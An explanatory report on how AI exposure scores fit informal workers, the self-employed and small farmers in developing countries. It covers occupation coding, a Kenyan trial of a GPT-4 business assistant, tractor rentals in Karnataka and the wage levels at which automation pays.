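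The choice of main job matters because her three jobs have quite different scores. *The Potential Distributive Impact of AI-driven Labor Changes in Latin America* (Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues, 2025) gives averages for broad occupation groups on several indices, including the ILO's 2023 index of exposure to generative AI and GENOE. Benítez-Rueda and Parrado created GENOE by using language models to simulate expert surveys on how likely AI is to replace each occupation, allowing for obstacles such as regulation and public acceptance.

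| Work | Occupation group | ILO, 2023 | GENOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming for the household | Subsistence farmers, fishers and gatherers | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Farming for sale | Market-oriented farmers | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Selling from a stall or shop | Sales workers | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Selling in the street | Street sales and service workers | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Sewing | Garment, food and wood crafts | 0.17 | 0.39 |

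A woman who farms for subsistence, runs a stall and sews scores 0.12 on the ILO index as a farmer and 0.38 as a stallholder. Averaging the scores for her three jobs, weighted by hours, gives about 0.20, which matches none of them. Her sewing scores close to farming on the ILO index but close to selling on GENOE, so the error from ignoring it depends on the index.

Her main work can also change with the season. At harvest she may farm for 50 hours a week and leave the stall closed, while in the dry season she may do no farm work and sell or sew every day. An interviewer could therefore record her as a farmer in one month and a trader in another. Spreading interviews over the year gives a better average for the country, but each person's record still covers only one week.

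If a stallholder's daughter minds the stall without pay, labour surveys count her as employed, as a contributing family worker, because the stall earns money. In Ciaschi and colleagues' Latin American data, such workers score slightly higher than the self-employed on the ILO index (0.264 against 0.257), and higher than employers, employees or the self-employed on GENOE. This may be because many of them help in shops. An estimate that weights jobs by pay would exclude these workers because they are unpaid.

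### When growing food stopped counting as employment

Under an international standard from 1982, people who produced goods for their own household could count as employed if those goods were an important part of what the household consumed. In 2013 the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which sets these standards, restricted employment to work for pay or profit. Growing food mainly for one's own household became "own-use production work", which surveys should measure separately.

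Whether producers count as employed depends on what they mainly intend to do with their output. A farmer who plants a crop mainly to sell it counts as employed even if her family eats some of it, but one who plants mainly to feed her family does not, even if she sells a small surplus.

Under the 2013 standard, the woman's 25 hours of farming no longer count as employment. The stall becomes her main job, and her score on the ILO index rises from 0.12 to 0.38, although her work has not changed. A neighbour who only farms for her household no longer counts as employed.

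For a whole country, removing a group of workers changes the mean exposure score as follows:

$$E' = \frac{E - s\,x}{1 - s}$$

Here $E$ is the original mean, $s$ is the share of workers removed, and $x$ is their average score. Burundi, the least exposed country in the data of Murugan and colleagues, shows how large the effect can be, because subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers make up about 80% of its recorded employment. If Burundi's statisticians stopped counting all of them, the figures would change roughly like this:

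| Burundi | Subsistence workers counted | Subsistence workers left out |
|---|---|---|
| People in employment | 100 | 20 |
| White-collar workers | 3 | 3 |
| White-collar share | 3% | about 15% |
| Mean exposure score | 0.144 | about 0.22 |

The new score would put the least exposed of the 141 countries level with India, at 0.217, even though nobody's work had changed. The share of workers above an exposure cut-off would rise even more in proportion. If 3 workers in 100 were above the cut-off and none of them farmed for subsistence, that share would go from 3% to 15%.

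This calculation gives the largest possible change, because some subsistence farmers also have a stall or a sewing business, as the woman does, and would still count as employed. The effect is also much smaller where few people farm for subsistence. In Panama, subsistence farmers make up 7% of employment, and leaving them out would raise the country's mean score on the ILO's 2023 index only from 0.273 to about 0.284.

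The standard can also change comparisons between men and women. Murugan and colleagues found women more exposed than men in 126 of 138 countries. Women were less exposed in India (0.200 for women against 0.224 for men) and Pakistan (0.197 against 0.234), where more women work in farming and household enterprises. If surveys in those two countries stopped counting women who farm mainly for their families, women's average score would rise and the gap could shrink or reverse.

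### Separate codes for farmers and sellers

In ISCO-08, farmers who grow for the market belong to group 61, subsistence farmers to group 63, and labourers on somebody else's farm to group 92. At four digits, someone who grows crops for sale could be coded as a field crop and vegetable grower (6111), while someone who grows them to eat would be coded as a subsistence crop farmer (6310).

ISCO-08 also has several codes for sellers. Group 52, sales workers, includes shopkeepers (5221), shop sales assistants (5223), stall and market salespersons (5211), and sellers of street food (5212). People who sell goods other than food in the street are coded 9520, in group 95, which is among the elementary occupations. A trader who loses her stall and starts selling the same soap in the street could therefore move from sales workers to elementary occupations.

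Countries seem to apply these distinctions very differently. The employment shares that Ciaschi and colleagues report include some unlikely ones.

| Country | Market farmers | Subsistence farmers, fishers and gatherers | Sales workers | Street sales and service workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 22.8% | none | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Ecuador | 15.9% | 2.8% | 12.4% | 2.5% |
| Peru | 13.3% | 0.02% | 13.3% | 2.5% |
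| Panama | 2.0% | 7.0% | 10.9% | 1.5% |

Bolivia's data show almost no street sellers, which is hard to believe because 74.7% of its jobs are informal, the highest share among the study's 14 countries. Bolivian coders probably put street sellers in group 52 with shop staff. It is just as surprising that Peru's data show almost no subsistence farmers, compared with 7% in Panama.

Six of the 14 countries record no subsistence farmers. A zero can mean that coders put every farmer in group 61, or that the survey leaves out people who farm mainly for their households. Argentina's survey covers only urban areas. These explanations affect an exposure estimate differently, and readers can't tell from the published table which one applies.

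If everyone recorded as a market farmer in Bolivia were really a subsistence farmer, correcting the records would lower the country's mean score on the ILO's 2023 index from 0.264 to about 0.244 and move it from 11th to 13th of the 14 countries. Recoding sales workers as street sellers would also lower the mean, since sales workers score 0.38 on that index and street sellers score 0.22. That recoding would not change the mean on GENOE, because both groups score 0.41 there.

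### How coarse the codes are

Separate four-digit codes help only if researchers can see them. Some surveys record occupations in less detail, and some agencies release less detail than they collect. In their 2026 study for the ILO and World Bank, Gmyrek and colleagues describe their core data as individual records with four-digit codes from 50 countries. But the appendix lists 49 surveys, and only about half have four-digit codes.

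| Detail of occupation codes | Surveys | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 26 | Mali, Pakistan, Peru |
| Three digits | 5 | Ethiopia, India, Benin |
| Two digits | 6 | Bolivia, Brazil, Zimbabwe |
| One digit | 12 | Cambodia, the United Kingdom, the United States |

Surveys of rich countries can also have coarse codes. They make up ten of the twelve surveys with one-digit codes, and the study took their records from PIAAC. The level of detail can also depend on which national survey researchers choose. The Mexican survey in this appendix has four-digit codes, but the one Ciaschi and colleagues used has only two-digit codes.

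For countries outside its collection of surveys, the study used published employment tables with two-digit codes. It assigned each group in those tables the average exposure of the same group in a similar "donor" country with four-digit data.

Suppose sales workers make up 15% of employment in a country with two-digit codes. In one possible donor, 80% of sales workers are in jobs that count as exposed, because most run stalls or serve in shops. In another, only 40% are, because more sell street food. Sales workers would add 12 percentage points to the country's exposed share if the first donor were used, and 6 if the second were.

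The researchers matched countries on characteristics such as income and internet use, but not on informality or on whether a survey counts people who farm for their own households. The algorithm could therefore match two countries whose sales workers do different jobs. The poorest countries also have few potential donors. Of the 20 low-income countries in the study's sample, only six appear in the appendix with four-digit codes: Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Mali, Rwanda, Togo and Zambia.

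Ciaschi and colleagues dealt with the same problem by averaging. Seven of their 14 countries had four-digit occupation codes, and the other seven, including Brazil and Mexico, had only two-digit codes. For each two-digit group, they calculated an employment-weighted average score in each country with four-digit codes, then took the simple average of those seven scores. A Brazilian clerk's score therefore reflects the mix of clerical jobs in countries such as Chile and Honduras.

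The two-digit results closely matched the four-digit ones. Peru, for example, scored 0.247 on the ILO's 2023 index with the two-digit averages and 0.26 with the four-digit codes. This supports using the averages to estimate mean scores, but the test covers only the seven countries whose data produced them, where the fit should be best. Estimating the share of workers above an exposure threshold would be a harder test.

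Some national occupation codes must be converted before exposure can be estimated. For the region's six largest economies, Ciaschi and colleagues had a ready-made official crosswalk only for Argentina. They built their own for the other five, in some cases starting from official ones. For Colombia, they also used education to help assign occupations. More educated Colombians may therefore have higher exposure scores partly because their education helped determine their occupation code.

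### The gap between formal and informal workers

Three groups of researchers have compared the exposure of formal and informal workers in Latin America, and all found formal workers more exposed. *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024) applied the ILO's 2023 index to surveys from across the region. Depending on the country, 26% to 38% of jobs had some exposure to generative AI, and 2% to 5% were exposed to automation. Formal jobs had higher average exposure to both automation and augmentation.

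Azuara, Ripani and Torres (2024), in *AI and the Increase of Productivity and Labor Inequality in Latin America*, used Eloundou and colleagues' scoring method for Chile, Mexico and Peru. According to a summary from the Inter-American Development Bank, AI could affect more than 10% of tasks in about three-quarters of jobs in each country. Raising the cut-off to 40% of tasks reduced the share of jobs to 20% in Chile, 9% in Mexico and 6% in Peru. Chile and Peru look alike until the cut-off is raised, so a gap between formal and informal workers could also depend on the cut-off. According to the summary, formal employees are more exposed, but it doesn't include the size of the difference.

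Ciaschi and colleagues report the size of the gap on four indices: the two already described, Felten's original AI index, and a version adjusted for complementarity. Because the indices have different scales, the last column shows each gap divided by the difference between the highest and lowest occupation-group scores.

| Index | Formal | Informal | Gap as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
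| Felten, original | 6.02 | 5.77 | 20% |
| ILO, 2023 | 0.309 | 0.238 | 12% |
| Felten, adjusted for complementarity | 4.50 | 4.46 | 2% |
| GENOE | 0.288 | 0.272 | 3% |

The gap is clear on the first two indices but almost disappears on the other two, which come closer to measuring replacement. GENOE scores teachers (0.17) and health professionals (0.14) low, though many of them have formal jobs, and scores street sellers and garment workers fairly high. The claim that informal workers are less exposed is therefore much better supported for exposure in general than for the risk of replacement.

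Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, review all three studies and conclude that "informality dramatically reduces measured AI exposure". This overstates the result, because the gap is modest on two of the four indices and informality does not directly affect a worker's score on any of them.

### Two definitions of an informal job

The table above uses the productive definition of informality. In the 2024 study by Gmyrek and colleagues, which draws on the same harmonised surveys, this definition covers three groups: self-employed people without a higher-education degree, employees of private firms with five or fewer workers, and workers with no income. It considers only the main job, so a schoolteacher who runs an unregistered shop in the evenings is classed as formal and her shop is not counted.

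This definition classifies workers partly by education. An architect who works alone without registering a business counts as formal because she has a degree, while a tailor in the same position counts as informal. Since exposure generally rises with education on Felten's and the ILO's indices, some of the exposure gap between formal and informal workers comes from the definition.

The legal definition avoids this problem because it classifies employees by whether they have a right to a pension through their job. It gives a gap of about the same size on the ILO's 2023 index (0.317 against 0.237), so the education rule can't be the main reason for the gap. But it covers only employees, so it leaves out own-account workers such as the woman with the stall.

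### How much of the gap is real

Each occupation has one score, whoever does the job, so the measured gap comes entirely from the different jobs that formal and informal workers hold. If the scores for the two groups could differ, the full gap would have two parts:

$$E_F - E_I = \sum_o (s_{o,F} - s_{o,I})\,x_{o,F} + \sum_o s_{o,I}\,(x_{o,F} - x_{o,I})$$

$F$ and $I$ stand for formal and informal workers. The first sum covers differences in which jobs the two groups hold, and the second covers differences in what they do under the same job title. The Latin American studies measure the first sum and set the second to zero.

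The difference in occupations between formal and informal workers is real to the extent that the occupation codes are right. Formal workers include more office clerks and professionals, and informal workers include more farmers, street sellers and builders. But two-digit codes hide some of this difference. A supermarket cashier and a street food seller both belong to group 52, so they get the same score where only two digits are available, even though the cashier is more likely to have a formal job. Murugan and colleagues suggest that differences between occupations within a two-digit group may matter more than differences in how people do the same occupation.

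The second part could be positive or negative. An informal bookkeeper who keeps accounts by hand may have less use for AI than one in a bank. If informal workers' true scores were on average 0.03 lower than those of formal workers with the same job titles, the gap of 0.071 on the ILO's 2023 index would grow to about 0.10. But a woman who runs her own stall has to choose stock, set prices and track debts, while a shop assistant may only serve customers, so AI might be able to help with more of the stallholder's work.

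Controlling for other characteristics doesn't measure this second part. Gmyrek and colleagues report that the general patterns in their 2024 study, including higher exposure in formal jobs, also held in a regression that considered several characteristics together. But in a regression that compared only people with the same four-digit code, the gap between formal and informal workers would be exactly zero, because they all have the same score.

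The same study did account for one difference within occupations, computer use at work. The researchers used PIAAC data to estimate how the probability of using a computer varied with a person's occupation, age, sex and education, and with national income and internet access. They predicted this probability for workers in the Latin American surveys and multiplied it by exposure. For example, if 23% of a group had jobs that AI could augment and 70% used a computer, the estimated share with both would be about 16%. On this measure, nearly half of the jobs that AI could augment lacked a computer.

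Informality isn't among the predictors of computer use, so a registered bookkeeper and an unregistered one of the same age, sex and education in the same country get the same prediction. The adjustment can widen the gap between formal and informal workers only through differences in their occupations and in characteristics such as schooling.

Ciaschi and colleagues, also using PIAAC data, found that tasks within occupations were broadly similar in Chile and the United States, which gives some support for using American scores in Chile. The comparison is weaker evidence for informal workers, because it doesn't separate them and Chile has the smallest informal share of the 14 countries, at 28.9%. Job advertisements also contain information about tasks, but they are no better for studying informal workers. A woman who sews for her neighbours doesn't advertise her own job, and Hurulle and Ekanayake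 note that online postings over-represent formal, white-collar and digital work.

Ciaschi and colleagues also tried adding informality to the score directly. Their formula reduces a worker's exposure if the job is informal, if the worker belongs to a union, or if labour in the occupation is cheap compared with the United States. The three conditions have equal weight. When the adjustment is at full strength, informality alone moves a worker's score one-third of the way from the occupation's original score to the lowest score of any occupation.

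For bookkeeping and similar clerks, this would lower the score on Felten's original index from 6.41 to about 6.05. That 0.36 reduction is larger than the average gap of 0.25 between formal and informal workers on that index. But the researchers assumed the one-third to illustrate the method and did not measure how much less AI could do for an informal clerk.

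## What does automation mean for the self-employed and small farmers?

Exposure estimates are easiest to interpret for someone with an employer. If software can do most of a bookkeeper's tasks for less than her wage, her employer can buy the software and dismiss her. A woman who runs her own market stall has no employer to dismiss her, so if automation displaces her, it must do so in another way. According to the World Bank, almost 90% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves.

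### What replaces the employer's decision

When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, the firm keeps the saving and the worker loses the wage. A self-employed worker pays for the machine herself and keeps whatever it earns, so she has little reason to buy one that she expects to make her poorer.

The greater threat to a self-employed worker is that a rival automates, produces more cheaply and can charge less. She then has to cut her own price or lose customers. Her customers may also stop needing her. For example, a man who used to pay a letter-writer outside the post office can dictate the letter to a chatbot on his phone.

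A hypothetical tailor sells 50 dresses a month at $4 each. Cloth and thread cost her $1.50 per dress and rent is $25 a month, so she earns $100 a month. A faster sewing machine, at $20 a month, would let her make 70 dresses in the same time. The table assumes that she can sell all 70 and that the price falls to $3 once her rivals have the machine.

| Who buys the machine | Dresses sold | Price | Sales | Costs | Her income |
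|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | $4 | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| Only the tailor | 70 | $4 | $280 | $150 | $130 |
| Only her rivals | 50 | $3 | $150 | $100 | $50 |
| Everyone | 70 | $3 | $210 | $150 | $60 |

If a dressmaker earning $100 a month buys the machine before her rivals do, she gains $30 a month. If only her rivals buy it, her income falls to $50, even though she makes as many dresses as before. Buying the machine at that point is still worthwhile because it raises her income to $60, but she still earns $40 less than she did at the start, and most of the benefit has gone to people who buy dresses.

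### Losing income without losing a job

A 25% fall in price cost the tailor 50% of her income because her expenses stayed the same. If sales and costs don't change, the general rule is:

$$\text{Share of income lost} = \frac{\text{percentage fall in price}}{\text{income as a percentage of sales}}$$

The tailor keeps half of her sales as income, so the loss is 25 ÷ 50, or one half. A market trader who keeps only 10% of her sales would lose half her income if prices fell by just 5%, unless her wholesaler also charged her less. She would lose the same amount if she kept her prices and sold half as much, even though she still spent all day at the stall.

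Under the one-hour rule, labour surveys would still count both women as employed. Suppose instead that two tailors each earned $100 in someone else's workshop, and the workshop lost half its orders. The owner might dismiss one of them, and the statistics would show one job lost. If two self-employed tailors with the same earnings each lost half their income, they would also lose $100 between them, but the statistics would show no jobs lost. Their loss still counts as displacement if a technology caused it, because displacement includes lost earnings. Falling prices alone don't show that technology was the cause, since a laid-off clerk who takes up sewing would also push prices down.

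### What an hour of saved time is worth

A tool can also save the owner time without changing what she sells. An employer who needs fewer hours of work can pay for fewer hours, but a self-employed person gains money only if she can use the extra time to earn more.

Self-employed people often can't put the time that automation saves them to productive use. According to a project description from STEG, a research programme on economic growth and structural change, the owner of a tiny Kenyan firm may meet all of the day's demand in a few hours and spend much of the rest waiting for customers. *Slack and Economic Development* (Walker, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measured how fully a large sample of Kenyan firms used their labour and equipment, and found higher use in larger firms and in places with better access to markets. If a chatbot does a village shopkeeper's accounts in ten minutes instead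 of an hour, she may spend the other 50 minutes waiting for customers.

A self-employed farmer's time still has some value to her, even if no one would pay for it. Agness, Baseler and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that value by offering farming households in western Kenya real trades between casual farm work, cash and a lottery ticket for an irrigation pump. The value people placed on an hour varied with what they were trading it for. After modelling the distortions behind these inconsistent valuations, they suggested valuing self-employed people's time at 60% of the market wage as a rule of thumb.

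In an article for VoxDev, the same economists reviewed 106 studies of how programmes affected the profits or revenues of self-employed people. Most of the studies ignored the owner's time or valued it at zero. If the market wage is $1 an hour, a tool that saves ten hours a month is worth nothing when time is valued at zero, $6 by the rule of thumb and $10 at the full wage. Valuing time at zero can also make a tool look better than it is. If an AI assistant raised profit by $5 a month but took ten extra hours to use, a study of profits alone would count it as a success.

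### A trial of AI advice for Kenyan businesses

The best direct evidence on small business owners comes from a randomised trial in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). Starting in May 2023, the researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners, whose businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. About half the owners got free use of a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released that March. The rest got a written business guide, which the researchers expected few people to use.

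The assistant answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The researchers had told it to tailor its advice to small Kenyan businesses, so it might suggest a *chama*, an informal savings group, to an owner who needed money, instead of venture capital. The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began, and combined the owners' revenues and profits into one measure of performance.

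On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But the published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports different effects for owners who had been doing well before the trial and those who had not.

| Owners | Effect of the AI assistant on performance |
|---|---|
| All | None detectable |
| Below the median before the trial | Nearly 10% worse |
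| Above the median before the trial | Possibly more than 15% better |

The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones. In the 2024 version, the harm was very unlikely to be due to chance, while the estimated benefit was less precise and its margin of error just included zero.

The weaker owners used the assistant about as much as the stronger ones and asked about similar things. A model that Otis and colleagues trained to predict an owner's group from the questions did no better than chance. The advice was similar too. The difference seems to lie in which suggestions the owners followed. Among weaker owners, 39% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Stronger owners were more likely to describe specific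 changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

This explanation is plausible, but the analysis behind it was exploratory. Such advice could do harm. For example, an owner who keeps half of her sales revenue as income loses 10% of that income if she cuts prices by 5% and the discount doesn't bring in more customers.

The World Bank attributes the split partly to high performers getting more tailored advice from the chatbot, whereas the researchers found that both groups received similar advice. Asking better questions might help weaker owners if the advice was the problem, but if the problem was how they used it, they would need help choosing among suggestions. Newer models may give better advice than GPT-4 did, but owners would still have to decide what to act on.

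AI had more equal effects where it helped with a narrower task. In one study the Bank lists, an AI navigation system reduced the productivity gap between high- and low-skilled taxi drivers by 14%. Those drivers had only to decide whether to follow a suggested route, whereas the average Kenyan owner received nearly two dozen suggestions about anything from chicken farming to bankruptcy.

The Kenyan sample was also unusual. The median owner was 26, had a degree and had been in business for a year. All the owners used Facebook and were willing to complete three surveys before the trial began. An older stallholder with little schooling might respond differently. And because there were only 640 owners spread across the country, the trial could show how adopting AI affects an owner, but not how she is affected when most of her competitors adopt it.

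There is little survey evidence on how many self-employed people use AI. Among formal firms with 5 to 19 workers, the World Bank found that an average of 17% had recently used a chatbot across India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, compared with 24% in the United States. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that kept mainly handwritten records used some form of AI. These surveys leave out unregistered businesses and those with fewer than five workers, where most self-employed people work.

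The trial also suggests that augmentation does not always raise earnings. The ILO–NASK index places market traders in a category that leans towards augmentation, but the weaker Kenyan owners, who continued to run their businesses with help from an AI assistant, earned less.

### Machines that replace field labour

A tractor does physical farm work that people or animals used to do. A chatbot may help a farmer decide when to sow or how much fertiliser to use, but somebody still has to sow the crop.

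*Mechanizing Agriculture* (Caunedo and Kala, 2022) reports a large field experiment on farm machinery in the Indian state of Karnataka. Caunedo and Kala worked with a company that rents out tractors and attachments with a driver. About 7,100 farmers in 190 villages took part in a lottery in 2019. Winners received vouchers for two or three hours of rental, depending on farm size, which was about a third of what a farmer typically used in a season. Some received half the value in cash.

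The vouchers raised the share of farmers who rented from the company from 11% to 41%. Farmers used the machines almost entirely to prepare the land, and those offered a voucher used about 1.4 more hours of machinery per acre. Everyone except hired men then worked noticeably less.

| Workers | Days per acre without a voucher | Change with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the family | 14.5 | −2.3 |
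| Women in the family | 9.0 | −1.5 |
| Hired men | 27.8 | No significant change |
| Hired women | 38.0 | −4.4 |

Most of the labour saving came after the machines had finished ploughing, because deeper ploughing leaves fewer weeds and straighter rows make later work easier to supervise. Weeding is one of the main jobs of hired women, so they lost the most days of work.

Without vouchers, hired women spent only about 1.2 days per acre preparing land, so replacing all of that work with machines would have reduced their work by 1.2 days per acre. They actually lost 4.4 days, mostly from jobs that people still did by hand. An exposure index that scores each task separately can't account for losses in tasks that machines didn't take over.

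The machines mainly saved families time and did not significantly raise farm revenue or profit per acre. Men in the family did most of the supervising, and they could do something else when the work needed less of it. Income from outside farming rose, mainly in households that already had some. The size of that rise is unclear because the 2022 version reports it as 3.6% in the introduction and about 40% in the results. Caunedo and Kala's *Mechanizing Agriculture* (2021), another version of the study, uses a model based on the experiment to estimate that the total benefit to farming households was equivalent to a 7.6% rise in consumption, with two-thirds of it coming from leisure.

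The experiment lasted one season, and the pandemic cut the final survey short at about 5,500 households. Because only some farmers in a village got cheaper machines, and only for a few months, the experiment can't show what would happen to wages or crop prices if every farmer had them for years.

### When saved labour is a gain

Whether a household benefits from a machine depends on whose labour it saves and what those people can do instead. For each acre,

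$$\text{Gain} = h\,w + f\,v - c$$

where $h$ and $f$ are the days of hired and family labour saved, $w$ is the daily wage, $v$ is what a day of family time is worth, and $c$ is the cost of the machine. Suppose that renting a machine costs $12 an acre and saves four days of work, with a daily wage of $5. The harvest stays the same.

| Whose work the machine saves | Value of a day | Value of four days | Household's gain |
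|---|---|---|---|
| Hired labourers | $5 | $20 | $8 |
| Family members who can find paid work | $5 | $20 | $8 |
| Family members whose time is worth 60% of the wage | $3 | $12 | $0 |
| Family members with no other use for their time | $0 | $0 | −$12 |

The last household would do better to keep weeding by hand. Family time is seldom worth nothing, though, because rest has value, as the Karnataka results suggest. But rest brings in no money, so a family short of cash may be unable to afford the machine even if the time saved is worth more to them than the rental.

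In the first row, the farm household gains $8 but the labourers lose $20 in wages. Unless the labourers find other work, the machine reduces the village's total income. The division between owners and labourers matters even on small farms. In Karnataka, where the average farmer cultivated about 3.3 acres, hired labourers accounted for nearly three-quarters of the days worked.

Plot size affects how useful the saved time is. On one acre, saving four days spread over a season is unlikely to free anyone to take a job in town. On ten acres, the same machine saves 40 days. A family could use that time to plant more, but many families have no spare land. About 80% of Indian farmers' holdings are two hectares (roughly five acres) or less, according to J-PAL's *Vouchers to Help Farmers Access Rental Equipment Markets in India*, a summary of the Karnataka experiment.

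The lack of other work is often a bigger problem for women. *Gender and mechanization* (Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan, 2023) estimates that on Indian farms between 1999 and 2011, a 10% increase in mechanised tilling reduced women's farm labour by 5%, partly because there was less weeding to do. Women's employment outside farming did not rise to make up for it. In Karnataka, only about three in ten households without vouchers had any income from outside farming, so for many the saved days had no obvious paid use either.

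Falling crop prices also affect small farmers differently. If machines on large farms make maize cheaper, a smallholder who sells most of her crop loses income. A subsistence farmer who eats all her own maize is unaffected, and one who runs out before the next harvest and must buy more is better off. All three could have the same occupation code in a survey that doesn't separate farming for sale from farming for the household.

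### AI advice for farmers

AI advice is meant to improve a farmer's decisions, so it should mainly affect her harvest and costs. The World Bank sees a large unmet need for it. In Nigeria, one public adviser may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers, often giving them all the same advice. A language model can answer a question about a particular plot in the farmer's own language, and a voice service can work on a basic phone.

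The Bank collected results from several services, but they differ a lot in quality.

| Service | Reported result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ama Krushi, India | Better harvests and fewer severe crop losses | Randomised evaluation |
| Virtual Agronomist, seven African countries | Yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't use it | Users chose to join |
| NextGen Agroadvisory, Ethiopia | Wheat yields up 38% | The Bank doesn't describe the comparison |

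The largest gains come from the weaker comparisons. Farmers who sign up for Virtual Agronomist may already be more skilled than their neighbours, or better able to afford fertiliser, and the Bank warns that this could explain part of the difference. Its early assessments also found profits 2.7 to 4.7 times higher than before farmers used the service, but better weather or higher crop prices could also have raised profits.

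Ama Krushi has the most convincing evidence, but it's mainly evidence about phone advice. The service began in the state of Odisha in 2018 with recorded voice messages and menus, and added AI later. The evaluation, published in 2025, found benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. The Bank estimates that such a service can cost as little as $0.15 per farmer per year. At that cost, each farmer would gain about $1.35 to $2.25 a year. This is an excellent return for a government that can reach millions of people, but it would barely change any one farmer's income.

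Generative AI could do more because it can respond to a farmer's own situation, but it can also confidently give her wrong answers. The Bank's examples include the wrong pesticide concentration, the wrong dose of fertiliser and bad timing for planting. Advice that is sound in Kenya's Rift Valley may do harm in Bihar, India. A smallholder who follows bad advice from software may lose the crop her family planned to eat, whereas an employee who follows it usually still gets paid that month. The Kenyan business trial suggests that people who are already struggling may find it hardest to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

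Good advice can also lower prices if enough farmers follow it. Suppose each farmer in an isolated district sells 10 bags of maize at $20 each and earns $200. Better advice raises most farmers' harvests to 11 bags, and the extra maize pushes the local price down to $17. Those farmers earn $187, and a neighbour without a phone, who still harvests 10 bags, earns $170. Families who buy maize benefit from the lower price. In a district with good roads, traders would carry the surplus elsewhere, so the price would fall less and the farmers who used the advice would keep more of the gain.

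The ILO–NASK index classifies subsistence farmers as not exposed. But one decision about seed or sowing dates can affect a whole year's harvest, so a farmer's income may depend on AI much more than her score suggests.

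## When does automation pay where labour is cheap?

Automation pays when a machine's full cost per unit of output is below the wage cost of producing that unit by hand. A business comparing its monthly costs should automate if

$$\frac{K + R + S}{Q} < \frac{w}{q}$$

Here $K$ is the purchase price and interest, spread over the months the machine will last. $R$ is the running cost, including power, an internet connection and repairs. $S$ is the pay of the people who supervise the machine, and $Q$ is its monthly output. On the right, $w$ is a worker's monthly wage and $q$ is her monthly output. Most exposure scores contain none of these terms.

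### A cashier at two wages

The World Bank gives the example of shops where sensors and software let customers pay without stopping at a checkout. Several high-income countries have such shops, but developing countries rarely do, because cashiers there earn much less than the equipment and its maintenance would cost.

The Bank gives no prices, so the figures below are invented. A shop makes 24,000 sales a month and employs four cashiers. An automated system could do their work, but the shop would still need one attendant, paid the same as a cashier.

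| Monthly cost | High-wage shop | Low-wage shop |
|---|---|---|
| Wage per person | $3,000 | $150 |
| Four cashiers | $12,000 | $600 |
| **Cost per sale with cashiers** | **50 cents** | **2.5 cents** |
| Equipment ($K$) | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Software, power, connection and repairs ($R$) | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| One attendant ($S$) | $3,000 | $150 |
| **Cost per sale with automation** | **27.5 cents** | **15.6 cents** |

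Automation nearly halves the cost of a sale in the high-wage shop but raises it about sixfold in the low-wage one. The system saves three workers' wages and costs $3,600 a month to own and run, so it breaks even at a monthly wage of $1,200. If wages in the low-wage country grew by 5% a year and the system's cost stayed the same, they would reach that level in about 43 years. At current wages, the system would break even there if its cost fell to an eighth of what it is now.

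Unreliable electricity makes the comparison worse. If the shop needed a generator costing $300 a month, the break-even wage would rise to $1,300.

Whether automation pays also depends on the size of the business, and most people in poorer countries work in very small ones. A shop with one cashier would save nothing by automating the checkout if it still needed an attendant. For a stallholder who works alone, the machine has to cost less than her own time, which may be worth less than the market wage.

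Garment making is similar. Automatic cutting and sewing equipment has existed for decades, but the World Bank reports that factories in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Viet Nam seldom use it. They mostly have the power and skills to use it, but local labour is cheaper. Frey and Osborne may have been right that machines could replace both cashiers and sewing machine operators, but their scores alone would not have predicted which countries would use the machines.

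### Why low wages protect less against software

A chatbot needs no sensors or sewing equipment, and many of its users already own a phone. The main costs are the charge for using the AI and the time a person spends instructing it and checking its work. If a job takes $t$ hours by hand and $u$ hours with AI, the AI pays when

$$c < w_h\,(t - u)$$

where $c$ is the charge for the AI and $w_h$ is the hourly wage.

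Suppose a clerk needs 15 minutes to write a letter, or five minutes to instruct a chatbot and check its draft. The ten minutes saved are worth $2.50 at a wage of $15 an hour and 12.5 cents at 75 cents an hour. If the draft costs one cent, using the chatbot saves the employer money at both wages, though less at the lower one.

Low wages can still protect workers from being replaced by AI that costs more than they do. An AI agent that charges $10 for a day's office work would save money where that day costs $120 in wages, but not where it costs $6. That protection may not last long. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, ignoring the time needed to check its work, the agent's charge would drop below $6 in under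 three months and to about 77 cents in a year.

The cost of running language models is falling at an uncertain rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even at the slowest of these rates, the $10 agent would become cheaper than the $6 worker in about five months.

These estimates hold performance constant, so a business that always buys the newest model may not see its bill fall. A model that passes a science or mathematics test may still be unable to do a particular office job. Cheaper AI also saves little on a task where checking is already the main cost. In the letter example, the clerk's five minutes of checking cost six times as much as the draft, even at the lower wage.

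Cheaper AI lowers only part of the cost of robots and automated shops. If software accounted for $400 of the checkout system's $3,600 monthly cost, making the software free would lower the break-even wage from $1,200 to about $1,067. Cameras, motors and installation would still cost nearly as much.

A large upfront purchase is also riskier than a monthly subscription, which an owner can usually cancel. If she buys equipment that soon becomes obsolete, she may not recover her money. The World Bank points out that businesses may put off adopting AI because they don't know how quickly it will improve or how far its cost will fall.

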